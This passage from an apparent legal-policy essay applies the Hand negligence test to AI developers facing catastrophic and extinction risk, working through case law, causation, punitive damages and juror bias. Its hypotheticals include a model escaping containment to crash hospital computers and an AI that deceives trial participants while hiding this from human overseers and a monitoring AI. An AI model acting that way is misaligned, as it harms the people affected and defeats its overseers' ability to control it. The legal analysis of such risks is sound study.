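The best American support for Ramakrishnan's position comes from a case about the diet drug Redux. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in April 1996, with a prominent warning that it could cause pulmonary hypertension, a dangerous lung condition. Its maker, Wyeth, withdrew it in September 1997 after reports that it was also linked to heart disease. Catherine Lance took it for several months in 1997 and died of pulmonary hypertension in 2004. Her mother sued, arguing that the precaution Wyeth should have taken was to keep Redux off the market. She did not challenge the warning, because she believed that no warning could have made the drug fit to sell.

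Wyeth replied that patients could sue a drug company only over impurities or inadequate warnings. Justice Saylor rejected this argument in *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), writing for a four-to-two majority of the Pennsylvania Supreme Court. He described a drug company's duty as a continuum, on which a modest danger may call for a warning and a greater danger for a stronger one. If the company knows or should know that a drug is too dangerous for anyone to use, it must keep the drug off the market or withdraw it. FDA approval could help show that Wyeth had been careful, but it did not bar the suit.

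The mother also did not need to propose a safer version of Redux, which would have been a different drug. The court suggested that a plaintiff might instead point to other treatments that patients could have used. In an AI case, the equivalent would be an older or weaker model. If most users could have done nearly as well with last year's model, releasing the new one brought little benefit to weigh against its danger.

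The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania soon sent another case, *Owens v. Wyeth* (2014), back to a lower court to reconsider in light of *Lance*. But the law firm Arnold & Porter (2014) warned, with good reason, that *Lance* is narrower than some of its language suggests. Wyeth had asked for judgment without a trial, so the court had to assume that the mother's allegations were true. It did not decide that Redux was too dangerous to sell. Saylor also emphasised that any decision should be read in light of its facts, and the facts he assumed were extreme, with risks that outweighed the benefits for every class of patient.

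A frontier model would rarely be so bad for its users that it was "too dangerous to be used by anyone". Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction. If a life is valued at $14.2 million, each person's expected loss is $14.20, so a user who gains $200 from the model is better off with it. If 100 million people each gain $200, their total benefit is $20 billion. But the risk falls on all eight billion people, for a total expected loss of $114 billion. The release therefore fails the Hand test, even though every user gains more than they can expect to lose.

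*Lance* did not have to address risks to bystanders because Redux endangered the people who took it. A court could extend the reasoning in *Lance* to bystanders. Lord Reid's remark in the cricket case that people should not play on a ground where they cannot do so without substantial risk would support this. But it would go beyond what *Lance* decided, and *Lance* does not bind courts outside Pennsylvania.

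### The risk that remains

Ramakrishnan uses an example of three safety regimes to illustrate the comparison a court would have to make. In the example, a developer faces a 2% risk of causing $200 billion of damage. Each step up to the comprehensive regime passes the marginal Hand test, so that regime has the lowest total cost to society.

| Safeguards | Cost of safeguards | Remaining expected loss | Total |
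|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $4 billion | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | $2 billion | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | $1 billion | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | $200 million | $400 million |

Even the comprehensive regime leaves a 0.1% chance of disaster:

0.001 × $200 billion = $200 million

If no other safeguard exists, a court that asks only about safeguards will find that the developer did everything required. A court that accepts Ramakrishnan's argument will also ask whether the release was worth this remaining risk. The precaution is withholding the model, and its burden is the benefit that people would lose, including people who never pay the developer. Releasing the model is negligent if that benefit is less than $200 million.

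The answer depends on when the developer decides. Before it spends anything, it should go ahead only if it expects benefits of more than $400 million, enough to cover both the safeguards and the remaining risk. Once it has paid for the safeguards, withholding the model won't recover that money, so benefits of $200 million are enough to cover the remaining risk. Earlier decisions, such as whether to start training a model, must therefore meet a higher standard.

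The benefit needed to justify a release also depends on how careful the developer has been. A model that brings $1 billion of benefits is easily worth releasing under the comprehensive regime, but releasing it under the basic regime would be negligent because the remaining expected loss is $2 billion. A model that improves on its predecessor by only $150 million should not be released even with every safeguard in place.

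When the possible loss is extinction, a far smaller remaining risk can outweigh the benefits. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a 2024 podcast interview, Weil told Filan that a developer should wait if it thinks release would carry a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction. It might wait six months, for example, for researchers to develop better tools for understanding how models work. If delay costs $1 billion a month, that wait costs $6 billion. If extinction is counted as a loss of $114 quadrillion, the wait is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about 1 in 19 million, or roughly a twentieth of the original risk.

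Weil names a precaution that the Hand test could require, which is holding a model back. He and Ramakrishnan agree that a responsible developer would sometimes do this, but they disagree about whether a court would reach the same conclusion.

### Would the precaution have prevented the harm?

A plaintiff who proves breach must still show that the precaution would probably have prevented the accident. If the precaution in each of the three regimes prevents some disasters and causes none, the share it would have prevented is (P₀ − P₁) / P₀, where P₀ is again the risk without the precaution and P₁ is the risk with it. That share must be more than half.

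| What the developer had | What the plaintiff names | Share of disasters prevented |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | Basic regime | 50% |
| No safeguards | Comprehensive regime | 95% |
| Basic regime | Advanced regime | 50% |
| Basic regime | Comprehensive regime | 90% |
| Advanced regime | Comprehensive regime | 80% |
| Comprehensive regime | No release | 100% |

A plaintiff suing a developer that had no safeguards would narrowly lose by arguing only that it should have adopted the basic regime, because the disaster was as likely as not to have happened even with that regime. The plaintiff can avoid this problem by naming the comprehensive regime instead, as the flood victim did by naming a higher wall.

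The Hand test compares a precaution's cost with the absolute reduction in risk multiplied by the size of the loss, so a large enough loss can justify a precaution that reduces the risk only slightly. Causation depends instead on the proportion of the risk that the precaution would have removed, regardless of the size of the loss. Suppose a $10 million monitoring system would have cut the risk of the $200 billion disaster from 1% to 0.9%. Leaving it out was plainly negligent, because it would have reduced the expected loss by $200 million. But the developer would probably not have to pay, because the system would have prevented only one in ten such disasters.

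A developer could omit ten such systems and give the same answer about each. The plaintiff's best response is to cite all ten omissions together. If each system would have removed a different tenth of the risk, all ten would have cost $100 million and prevented the disaster. Courts may also accept weaker proof when the breach was serious. Grady quotes an 1885 Louisiana decision about negligence that "greatly multiplies the chances of accident", and observes that such cases need less separate evidence of causation.

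A plaintiff who names the release itself as the negligent act avoids most of these difficulties. An unreleased model could not have helped a customer attack a power grid, although the developer could still argue that the attacker would have used a rival's model. It is harder to argue that the developer should have delayed the release, because the plaintiff would have to show that six more months would probably have produced a solution. If researchers still have none at the time of the trial, that will be almost impossible.

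### When the judge decides

Weil explained to Filan that judges decide what duty of care a defendant owed, and juries decide whether the defendant breached it. If a judge rules that there was no duty, the case ends without reaching a jury, even if the plaintiff has good evidence of breach and causation.

California judges often use these rulings to reject burdensome precautions. In *Parsons v. Crown Disposal* (1997), which Grady describes, a noisy garbage truck frightened a horse near a riding trail, and the horse threw its rider. The rider said the company should have changed its collection hours, closed off the area with warning signs, or given riders its schedule. The California Supreme Court thought all of this too burdensome and held that the company owed no duty. It would have seen the case differently if the driver had noticed the horse, since waiting a moment would have been easy.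 Grady considers this in effect a Hand test that judges use to limit what juries can demand. An AI developer whose own tests revealed a specific danger would be more like a driver who had seen the horse.

Ramakrishnan quotes a comment on section 7 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts that addresses claims against an activity as a whole. Under the comment, if a plaintiff objects to the defendant making the product at all, a judge deciding whether to rule that there was no duty may weigh competing social concerns and the interests of the groups affected. This implies that such a claim is possible, since otherwise no special rule would be necessary to stop it. But it also lets judges stop the kind of claim that someone challenging an AI release would bring.

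Ramakrishnan accepts that judges may need to dismiss many claims early when people have misused a model, because fear of liability could keep widely beneficial capabilities off the market. He thinks judges are much less likely to dismiss a claim when the model itself has done something outrageous, such as encouraging a child to commit suicide or stealing from a stranger. That seems right, because a judge who dismissed such a claim would have to say that a developer owes no duty of care to people its product harms in these ways.

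Ramakrishnan has the better argument on the legal principle. Nothing in the definition of negligence exempts the decision to release a product, and *Lance* treats keeping a product off the market as an ordinary precaution. Weil goes too far in saying that courts would have no precaution to point to. But his prediction about results is probably more accurate for a model that is useful to millions of people and has a small, disputed chance of causing catastrophe. *Lance* involved a product that supposedly benefited nobody. For a valuable model, the plaintiff would have to prove that the remaining risk outweighed all the benefits, even though nobody can measure the risk and the developer knows the most about the benefits. Many judges would prefer to leave that comparison to legislators, as Judge Gillmor did with the collider.

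A sensible plaintiff would therefore name several precautions rather than rely on the release alone. They could first allege a missing test or a weak safeguard, then argue that the release should have been restricted, and challenge the decision to release the model at all only as a last alternative.

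## What happens when a smaller AI accident reaches a jury?

Nobody can claim damages after an extinction, so unless someone sues to stop a release in advance, juries will apply the Hand test only after smaller accidents in which a model has hurt some people. Even then, the disputed precaution may be one the developer should have taken mainly to prevent a catastrophe. Whether the victims can use that larger danger to support their claim depends on a rule about which harms a careless defendant has to pay for.

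### Which harms a careless defendant pays for

A jury deciding breach considers every risk that a reasonable person would have foreseen, including risks that never caused harm. But Section 29 of the Restatement (Third) limits liability to "harms that result from the risks that made the actor's conduct tortious" (reprinted in Reynolds and Scales, 2010, *New Duty and Causation Analysis*).

Justice Hecht (2009), in *Thompson v. Kaczinski*, repeats the Restatement's example of a hunter who hands a loaded shotgun to a child. The child drops the gun and breaks a toe. The hunter does not have to pay for the toe, because handing over the gun was careless due to the risk that the child might shoot someone, not the risk that the gun might land on a foot.

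The case concerned a trampoline. An Iowa couple took it apart and left the pieces unsecured about 38 feet from a gravel road. A few weeks later, a storm blew the top onto the road, and a driver swerved to avoid it and rolled his car. The trial judge ended the suit early because the accident seemed unforeseeable. The Iowa Supreme Court reversed, holding that the jury should assess foreseeability when it decides breach.

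Hecht explained that under section 29, a judge must first consider the whole range of harms that could have made the conduct careless, and then ask whether a jury could reasonably include the plaintiff's injury among them. According to Day on Torts' *A New Way of Looking at Duty and Causation*, the court thought the answer was too unclear to decide without a trial. The injury does not have to match one of those harms exactly, but it must be "of the same general type" as the harm that made the conduct tortious (Steenson, 2023).

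### A model that shuts down a hospital network

Suppose a developer decides against a $50 million system for containing a model. The model escapes onto the internet and shuts down a hospital network's computers, and several patients die. Before the accident, a reasonable developer would have put the chance of such a shutdown at 2% without the system and 0.5% with it, and the loss at $400 million. The system would also have lowered the chance that an escaped model kills everyone by 1 in 10 million. If extinction is a loss of $114 quadrillion, the system would have reduced the expected loss by:

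Hospital shutdown: (0.02 − 0.005) × $400 million = $6 million

Extinction: 0.0000001 × $114 quadrillion = $11.4 billion

If the hospital shutdown were the only danger, the developer could reasonably have declined to spend $50 million on the safety system. Omitting the system was negligent only because of the risk of extinction. Causation is not an obstacle, because the system would have prevented three quarters of such shutdowns.

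The developer would compare the patients' deaths to the broken toe. It would argue that leaving out the system would have been reasonable without the risk of extinction, so the risk to hospitals cannot be what made the omission negligent. The patients' families would reply that the omission was careless because an escaped model might kill people, and this one did.

The families have the better argument. The child could have broken a toe just as easily with an unloaded gun, so the injury was unrelated to what made the gun dangerous. The patients died because the model escaped, which is also how the larger catastrophe would have begun. But the trampoline case does not settle the question, because nobody there used a much larger danger to justify the precaution. The developer could also describe the catastrophic risk more narrowly, as a highly capable model setting out to exterminate humanity,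 and argue that a clumsy agent crashing a hospital's computers is a different kind of event. *Bar Owners Take One on the Chin*, from the Center for Agricultural Law and Taxation, discusses a later Iowa case against a bar in which the court let the jury choose between plausible descriptions of the risk.

The claim would be weaker if the shutdown had only cost the hospital money, because negligence law often doesn't compensate purely financial loss. Ramakrishnan wants courts to extend the duty of care to economic and emotional injuries when a model behaves much like a serious human wrongdoer. A model that broke into a hospital's computers would probably qualify.

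The families could avoid the dispute by naming a cheaper precaution. Suppose a $2 million alarm would have cut the chance of a shutdown from 2% to 0.9%. The alarm would have reduced expected hospital losses by $4.4 million and prevented 55% of shutdowns, so the families could prove both breach and causation without mentioning extinction. A plaintiff's lawyer would probably prefer this argument whenever the evidence allowed it.

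### Weil's proposal for punitive damages

Even if the families won, the developer would pay only for the hospital accident, not for the $11.4 billion of expected loss that made the precaution necessary. Weil would fill this gap with punitive damages, which courts add to compensation to punish and deter. He wants the developer to pay for the risk when a smaller accident reveals it, because after a catastrophe, damages would bankrupt the company or no court would be left to award them.

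He calls such risks uninsurable. In the interview with Filan, he said that liability policies now tend to stop at around $10 billion, although his paper put the limit at $1 trillion.

Weil gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them, and hides this from its human overseers and from a second AI system that monitors it. The drug badly injures 100 participants, who each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The damages are:

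Compensation: 100 × $100,000 = $10 million

Punitive damages: 0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion, or $20 million for each participant

The jury would have to estimate the risk that the developer should have recognised when it deployed the system. The way the system failed is evidence of that risk, because a model that deceives its overseers is more worrying than one that miscalculates a dose. But Weil told Filan that jurors should not read too much into the accident, since the developer did not know the system would fail in this way.

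Under his proposal, the punitive damages should depend on how far an effort to prevent the actual accident would also have reduced the uninsurable risk. In the hospital case, the containment system would have reduced both the risk of the accident and the uninsurable risk, which supports a large award. If the obvious remedy were a filter that only blocked the model from hospital computers, the award should be small, because the filter would do little to prevent a wider catastrophe.

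Punitive damages become very large when they account for the risk of extinction. Weil gave Filan the example of a system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a million deaths and a 1 in a million chance of causing human extinction. The expected deaths are 100 from the smaller disaster and 8,000 from extinction. At $14.2 million per expected death, the punitive damages would be about $115 billion, more than ten times the insurance limit he mentioned. An award that size could bankrupt many developers, and a company that already expects to go bankrupt has no reason to fear a larger award.

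The award must also be larger if smaller accidents are rare. In the clinical-trial example, $2 billion matches the full risk only if a system that dangerous is almost certain to cause a smaller accident first. If the chance were one in ten, the developer would expect to pay only $200 million, and the award would have to be $20 billion to match the full risk.

Present law would not allow most of this. Punitive damages require malice or recklessness, which Weil thinks plaintiffs could seldom prove after an AI accident. The Constitution also limits how far punitive damages may exceed compensation, and a statute could not remove that limit. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court expected few awards of ten or more times the compensation to be valid, and the ratio in the clinical-trial example is 200 to 1. Weil notes that some precedents support high multiples. He thinks state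 courts can drop the malice requirement, but he would prefer legislation, because developers could then know the rule before the first accident.

A more basic worry is that developers would prevent the small accidents without addressing the larger danger. Suppose a developer could spend $5 million training its model to behave well in drug trials, or $500 million making it honest in general. The cheaper choice would avoid the lawsuit, but it would also suppress a warning that the model would still deceive people when the stakes were higher.

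Weil accepts that his proposal would work badly if small accidents were rare, or if the cheapest ways to prevent them did little to prevent catastrophes, though he sees no strong reason to expect either. His condition stops a court from imposing huge damages for an accident that a cheap measure unrelated to catastrophic risk would have prevented, but in that case the developer pays nothing for the catastrophic risk. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) also suggests compulsory liability insurance and a safety fund financed from punitive damages. Insurance would make developers pay before any accident, but an insurer that expected few small accidents would also expect few punitive awards and could charge a low premium.

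### Judging the risk after the accident

Weil told Filan that juries need not estimate the risk accurately, as long as their errors are not systematically biased in one direction. Psychologists have good evidence that hindsight bias pushes such estimates upward. People who know that an event happened tend to rate its earlier likelihood higher than people who do not know.

In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) tested this with a version of the Hand test. They showed 76 Stanford undergraduates slides with a recorded soundtrack about a new drawbridge in Duluth. If ice or debris lodged under the bridge in winter, the river could flood. An operator who could raise the bridge would cost the city $100,000 a year, and a flood would do $1 million of damage. Under that test, the city should hire the operator if the annual chance of a preventable flood was above 10%.

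One group watched a planning hearing and decided whether to hire the operator. The other two groups watched a trial with nearly identical testimony, but here the city had not hired an operator and a flood had damaged a bakery. For one of them, the judge also warned about hindsight and asked the students to imagine how events could have turned out differently.

| Group | Thought the city should hire, or should have hired, the operator |
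|---|---|
| Planning hearing, before any flood | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| Trial after the flood | 15 of 26 (57.7%) |
| Trial after the flood, with the judge's warning | 14 of 25 (56.0%) |

More than three quarters of the first group thought the operator was unnecessary, while a majority at the trials thought the city was negligent for reaching the same conclusion. The judge's warning made no significant difference.

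The students' probability estimates changed much less than their verdicts. Calculated from the published averages, the mean estimate was about 9% at the hearing and 13% at the trials. That small difference mattered because it crossed the break-even figure of 10%. In the hospital example, a similar increase in the chance of a shutdown, from 2% to 3%, would not change the answer. Jurors would have to put the chance at about 17% before preventing the shutdown alone seemed to justify the $50 million containment system. Hindsight is therefore most likely to decide a case in which the burden and the expected saving are already close.

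Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge several weaknesses. The students decided individually, while jurors deliberate, and nobody told them that a plaintiff bears the burden of proof. Some may have chosen a verdict first and then a probability to fit it. The error could also have been in the judgments made at the hearing, if people underestimate dangers that have not yet happened.

Bigus and Georgiou cite later studies, from 1998 and 2021, in which people who knew the outcome thought it more foreseeable and the defendant more negligent. They also report that this hindsight bias grows with the severity of the harm. The size of the effect in real trials is less certain. Lempert argued in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards* that the 1998 study did not justify its sweeping claims about juries. In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, MacCoun thought that such experiments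 can reveal a bias but not how strong it is in court, and noted that groups are somewhat less prone to hindsight bias than individuals.

None of these findings shows how jurors would judge a catastrophe that did not happen. Jurors in the hospital case might exaggerate the risk of a shutdown because they know the model escaped, and dismiss the risk of extinction because they know humanity survived. If so, hindsight would help the families prove that the accident was foreseeable, but make Weil's punitive damages harder to win.

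### Companies that weigh lives against costs

Viscusi's experiments with almost 700 people eligible for jury service suggest that jurors may penalize a developer, rather than credit it, for applying the Hand test before releasing a model. Participants read about a carmaker that could have prevented ten expected deaths by spending $40 million on a safer electrical system, or $4 million per life. The company had not made the change, and the victims' families had already received compensation. Participants decided whether to add punitive damages, and how much.

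| What the company did | Share favouring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No cost-benefit analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $800,000, the usual court award | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $3 million, the regulator's figure | No lower | $10 million |
| Analysis by a staff engineer, which the company did not use | 89% | $3 million |
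| Analysis, with an account of safety improvements that similar studies had produced | 76% | $1 million |

At $3 million a life, the change would have cost more than it saved, so the company had passed the Hand test. Participants still punished it, and more heavily than a company that had made no calculation. Viscusi suspects that they treated the company's own value of a life as a minimum, which their award had to exceed to send a message. If he is right, a developer that put the cost of human extinction at $114 quadrillion and then rejected a safeguard would give jurors an enormous figure to start from. Its best defence might be a record of safeguards it had adopted because of similar analyses.

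Real verdicts are harder to interpret. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages after six people were burned in a Chevrolet Malibu. The plaintiffs relied on a 1973 memo that put the value of a life at $200,000 and the value of preventing fuel fires at about $2.20 a car. Moving the fuel tank would have cost $8.59 a car. Viscusi calculates that with a proper value of $7 million a life, the change was worth about $77 a car. General Motors therefore failed the Hand test, and the jury may have been punishing it for a bad decision rather than for doing a cost-benefit calculation.

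Viscusi proposes barring plaintiffs from introducing a company's risk analysis as evidence if it followed federal methods and used the government's value of a life. The company would lose this protection if the analysis favoured a precaution and the company refused to take it. For an AI developer, the proposal would settle what value to place on each life but not what probability to assign to extinction, which is far more disputed.

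Jurors also have particular trouble with low-probability, high-loss risks such as AI catastrophe. Viscusi's *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* found, in a sample of almost 500 people, that errors in applying negligence rules were especially large for such risks. Judges did better, but his *How Do Judges Think About Risk?* found that they also made systematic errors about such events. Having judges decide instead of juries would therefore reduce these errors but not eliminate them.

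Weil's proposal would require jurors to calculate an award from a tiny probability and an enormous loss. *The Challenge of Punitive Damages Mathematics* gives reason to doubt that they could. Of 353 people asked to apply a formula for punitive damages to a series of cases, few reached the right figure, and many abandoned the formula when a plaintiff's lawyer suggested a number. A judge or a panel of experts could do the calculation instead, but they would still need an estimate of the probability.

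### What the chatbot suits show about breach

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother alleged that a chatbot contributed to her son's suicide. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims, including negligence, to continue. The judge had to assume at that stage that her allegations were true, so the ruling did not establish that the company had been careless. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026. Ramakrishnan also cites complaints against Character Technologies in Colorado and against OpenAI in California, including the one from Adam Raine's family, but these complaints are also allegations rather than findings.

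Plaintiffs like these can argue breach without estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe. With a life valued at $14.2 million, a $20 million safeguard is justified under the Hand test if it would prevent two deaths. The harm is also plainly the kind the safeguard was meant to prevent.

The Raine family alleges that OpenAI rushed its safety testing, which the company disputes. This allegation is less straightforward because, even if it is true, its link to Raine's death depends on what the missing tests would have examined. If they covered conversations with suicidal users, his death is the kind of harm that made skipping them careless. Skipping tests that covered only help with biological weapons might still have been negligent, but the family could not recover for his death on that basis.

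## Does the test condemn nearly every release or almost none?

In a suit over a chatbot's alleged role in a suicide, a court applying the Hand test compares the burden of a safeguard with the risk to a few lives. When everyone's life is at stake, a court can do the arithmetic correctly and find nearly every release of a frontier model negligent, or almost none. The result depends on how large a loss the court counts, how much risk it attributes to one release, and whether anyone can show that a precaution would have reduced that risk.

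### Four break-even reductions

The Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) projects a world population of 8.2 billion for July 2026. The loss from extinction is $116 quadrillion at the Department of Transportation's $14.2 million a life, and $410 trillion at Posner's $50,000. The table divides the costs of two precautions, $1 billion of extra testing and a delay that costs society $500 billion, by each of these losses.

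| Precaution | Life at $14.2 million | Life at $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion of extra testing | 1 in 116 million | 1 in 410,000 |
| Delay costing $500 billion | 1 in 233,000 | 1 in 820 |

The testing costs about 12 cents per person when shared among 8.2 billion people. At the official value of $14.2 million per life, that is worth paying to avoid at least a 1 in 116 million chance of death. At Posner's value of $50,000, the chance must be at least 1 in 410,000. The delay costs $61 per person, which is worth paying to avoid at least a 1 in 233,000 chance of death at the official value, or a 1 in 820 chance at Posner's.

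The next table shows what share of a release's risk each precaution must remove to be worthwhile. A precaution that would have to remove more than 100% of the risk cannot be worthwhile.

| Chance that the release causes extinction | Testing, $14.2 million a life | Testing, $50,000 a life | Delay, $14.2 million a life | Delay, $50,000 a life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 part in 1.2 million | 1 part in 4,100 | 1 part in 2,300 | 1 part in 8 |
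| 1 in 10,000 | 1 part in 12,000 | 1 part in 41 | 1 part in 23 | More than all of it |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 part in 116 | More than all of it | More than all of it | More than all of it |
| 1 in 1 billion | More than all of it | More than all of it | More than all of it | More than all of it |

Almost any precaution with some effect passes the test in the top row, and none can pass it in the bottom row. The choice of precaution and the value assigned to a life matter most in between.

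### How nearly every release becomes negligent

To get the result in the top row, a plaintiff needs a risk of about 1%, and some expert forecasts are that high. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert put the chance that AI kills more than 10% of humanity at 1% by 2030 and 5% by 2050 if AI progresses rapidly. If progress is slow, the figures were 0.08% and 1%.

If the plaintiff persuades the court that one release carries a 1% chance of extinction, the expected loss is $1.16 quadrillion, or about eleven years of world output. Jones makes a similar calculation for one American. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000, more than a year's GDP per person.

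A developer would then be negligent for refusing even a very weak precaution. If the $500 billion delay cut the risk by a thousandth, from 1% to 0.999%, it would still save $1.16 trillion in expected harm.

If the developer took that precaution, the plaintiff could name another. Suppose the developer can buy safeguards for $1 billion each, and each removes a thousandth of the remaining risk. Each is worth buying until the risk falls to about 1 in 116,000. Reducing the risk that far from 1% takes about 7,000 safeguards, which cost about $7 trillion. No developer has that much money, so any developer that releases the model will have omitted a safeguard that the test requires.

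The weak step is treating a forecast about AI in general as the risk of one release. The survey's comparison of two rates of progress is closer to what the marginal test requires. By 2030, rapid progress adds 0.92 percentage points to the median expert's estimate. A catastrophe of that size would kill at least 820 million people, so valuing each life at $14.2 million, the added expected loss is at least $107 trillion. That is a serious argument for slowing the whole field, but it applies much less to a single company, which can't slow the field by itself.

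### How almost none does

A developer's lawyer could reach the opposite result by arguing that the danger is too remote to be foreseeable, or that the loss includes only damages that somebody could recover. Johnson points out that the downside of an accident that quickly destroyed the planet might be "nothing" under the second argument.

The lawyer could also argue that nobody can prove the precaution would have reduced the risk, that a rival would have released a similar model anyway, or that the release brings large benefits to other people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* supports the argument about benefits. Its forecasts under rapid progress include over a million fewer deaths from diseases that doctors cannot now eradicate, and a ten-year rise in life expectancy. A million lives are worth $14.2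 trillion at the official value. A precaution that sacrificed all of them would have to lower the chance of extinction by 1 in 8,200. A single release could not plausibly produce the whole benefit, though a developer might claim that it did.

A judge could also find a developer not liable without doing any arithmetic. Ramakrishnan quotes a Restatement comment on ordinary commercial activities that some customers will abuse. Courts have held, for example, that car dealers have no duty to check whether buyers have driving licences. A court that treated releasing a model like selling a car would not reach the Hand test. The AI researcher Andrew Ng has similarly proposed liability for particular applications of AI but not for the underlying models. Ramakrishnan thinks complete immunity for misuse is indefensible.

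### Changing one assumption at a time

Suppose, as a case between the extremes, that a release carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction, and that $1 billion of testing the developer skipped would have removed 1% of that risk, or 1 in a million. At $14.2 million a life, the testing would have prevented an expected loss of $116 billion, 116 times its cost, so the developer was negligent. Each row of the table changes one assumption in this case to show which ones matter.

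| Change | Expected loss prevented | Burden | Negligent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $116 billion | $1 billion | Yes |
| The release carries a 1 in 100,000 risk | $11.6 billion | $1 billion | Yes |
| The court counts only the 343 million people in the US | $4.9 billion | $1 billion | Yes |
| The court values a life at $50,000 | $410 million | $1 billion | No |
| The release carries a 1 in 10 million risk | $116 million | $1 billion | No |
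| Testing also delays $500 billion of benefits to others | $116 billion | $501 billion | No |
| The court ignores risks below 1 in 1,000 | $0 | $1 billion | No |
| The court counts only recoverable damages | About $0 | $1 billion | No |
| Nobody can prove that testing reduces the risk | $0 | $1 billion | No |
| A rival's model would cause the same catastrophe anyway | $0 | $1 billion | No |

The expected saving is 116 times the burden, so an estimate has to be wrong by more than that factor to change the verdict. The verdict stays the same if the risk estimate is off by a factor of ten or if everyone who lives abroad is left out. Using Posner's value of life would change the verdict, but that is a poor reason to excuse the developer because it counts the improbability of the disaster twice.

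The last four changes differ because they reduce the saving to zero or nearly zero. The plaintiff then fails however large the loss is, even if the court counts every future generation. Much of the disagreement about whether AI releases are negligent is therefore about a few yes-or-no rulings, and better estimates of the value of life would not settle it.

Two of those rulings seem weak. Recoverable damages are the wrong measure of the loss. A cut-off at 1 in 1,000 has some support in the cricket case, but it would excuse the developer even if the missing safeguard had been free.

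The argument about rivals works only if their models would cause almost all the same catastrophes anyway. If 99 of every 100 catastrophes that testing would prevent were going to happen anyway through a rival's model, testing would still save $1.16 billion, slightly more than it costs. But the argument gets stronger as dangerous abilities spread. Ramakrishnan expects a time when many models can easily help with destructive cyberattacks. Publishing another one might then help defenders more than attackers, which would remove the case for withholding it.

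Large external benefits can reverse the verdict, but a more effective precaution can reverse it again. If the testing removed 5% of the risk instead of 1%, it would prevent $582 billion in expected harm, more than the $501 billion burden. The Hand test works as intended here, since both the burden and the harm prevented still affect the result.

### Proving that a precaution works

The difficulty of proof is the developer's best argument, partly because the developer and people close to it hold most of the knowledge. Ramakrishnan points out that former employees of AI companies started many of the leading organisations that test frontier models, and that these founders may still own shares in the companies. The organisations also depend on the companies for access to the models. A plaintiff may therefore struggle to find an expert who is able and willing to testify, even with all the necessary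 documents.

*Operational Agency*, a 2026 article on tracing blame for the conduct of AI systems, proposes that an AI system's own risk assessments could also supply the probability and the loss in Hand's formula, because a plaintiff could obtain them from the developer before trial. The burden would be the cost of safeguards such as content filters, human oversight, or a ban on creating certain other agents.

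Having a model estimate its own risk could work for common accidents. If a medical model recorded a 3% chance of error each time it suggested a dose, researchers could compare its estimates with what happened to patients. They cannot check an estimate of extinction risk this way. A model's assessment of its own danger also deserves the least trust when the model deceives its overseers.

Courts sometimes act without good proof that a precaution would have worked. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), which Ramakrishnan cites, a sailor fell overboard and the captain chose not to attempt a rescue. The crew had last seen the sailor more than five hours before noticing he was missing, so the chance of saving him was probably small. The appeals court still required the defendant to pay full damages. However, the decision relaxed the proof required for causation, not for breach. Everyone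 also knows that turning a ship around can save a drowning man, but nobody has comparable experience with safeguards against an AI system that tries to escape human control.

### Why both extremes weaken the incentive to take care

Ramakrishnan describes a developer that can release a model in two ways. Each carries a 1% chance of disaster, but the safer release would cause $1 trillion of damage and the riskier, more profitable one $5 trillion. Suppose the developer has assets of $500 billion and can't lose more than that. If courts hold it liable either way, its expected liability is $5 billion for both releases, so liability gives it no reason to choose the safer one.

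If courts never hold the developer liable, its expected liability is zero for both releases, and it again has no legal reason to prefer the safer one. It has such a reason only if the standard treats the two releases differently. If courts would find the safer release reasonable and the riskier one negligent, choosing the safer release saves the developer $5 billion. Even raising its chance of winning by ten percentage points would be worth $500 million.

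The example holds the chance of disaster fixed. If every release is negligent, taking care is no defence in court, but a precaution that makes disasters less likely still has some financial value because the developer has to pay damages less often. This is especially true for accidents the company can afford.

Ramakrishnan observes that a general counsel can tell executives that following the best testing practices may save the company from ruin in court. That advice is wrong if every release is negligent, or if none is. Ramakrishnan also cites studies in which damage to their reputations deterred companies more than the money they lost in lawsuits. But if courts found every developer negligent, customers and investors could hardly tell which companies to punish for carelessness.

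A company already facing a ruinous judgment may also take more risks, since only a very large profit could save it. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence law restrains this a little, because a company that might still win has more reason than one certain to lose to avoid reckless behaviour in the meantime, which could turn the jury against it.

Even a standard between the extremes has limited power over a developer that cannot pay for the harm it causes. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer with only $5 billion in assets chooses among three safety regimes. He thinks negligence would still give it a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive regime, which costs $200 million, but his figures don't support that for a purely self-interested company. With no safeguards, its expected liability is 2% of $5 billion, or $100 million, so it would rather risk liability than spend $200 million. It would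 buy the cheaper $50 million regime if courts accepted that as reasonable care. The developer expects to pay nothing for extinction under any rule, so liability can encourage precautions against extinction only if they would also prevent smaller disasters.

### Ranking precautions

The marginal Hand test partly solves this problem because it can rank precautions. Every precaution against extinction guards against the same loss, so the best one is the one that removes the most risk per dollar, whatever value the court gives to a life. People whose estimates of the value of life differ by a factor of 284 can still agree on which precaution to take first.

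Here are three precautions with made-up effects.

| Precaution | Burden | Cut in the chance of extinction | Saving at $14.2 million a life | Saving at $50,000 a life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent review | $10 million | 1 in 10 million | $11.6 billion | $41 million |
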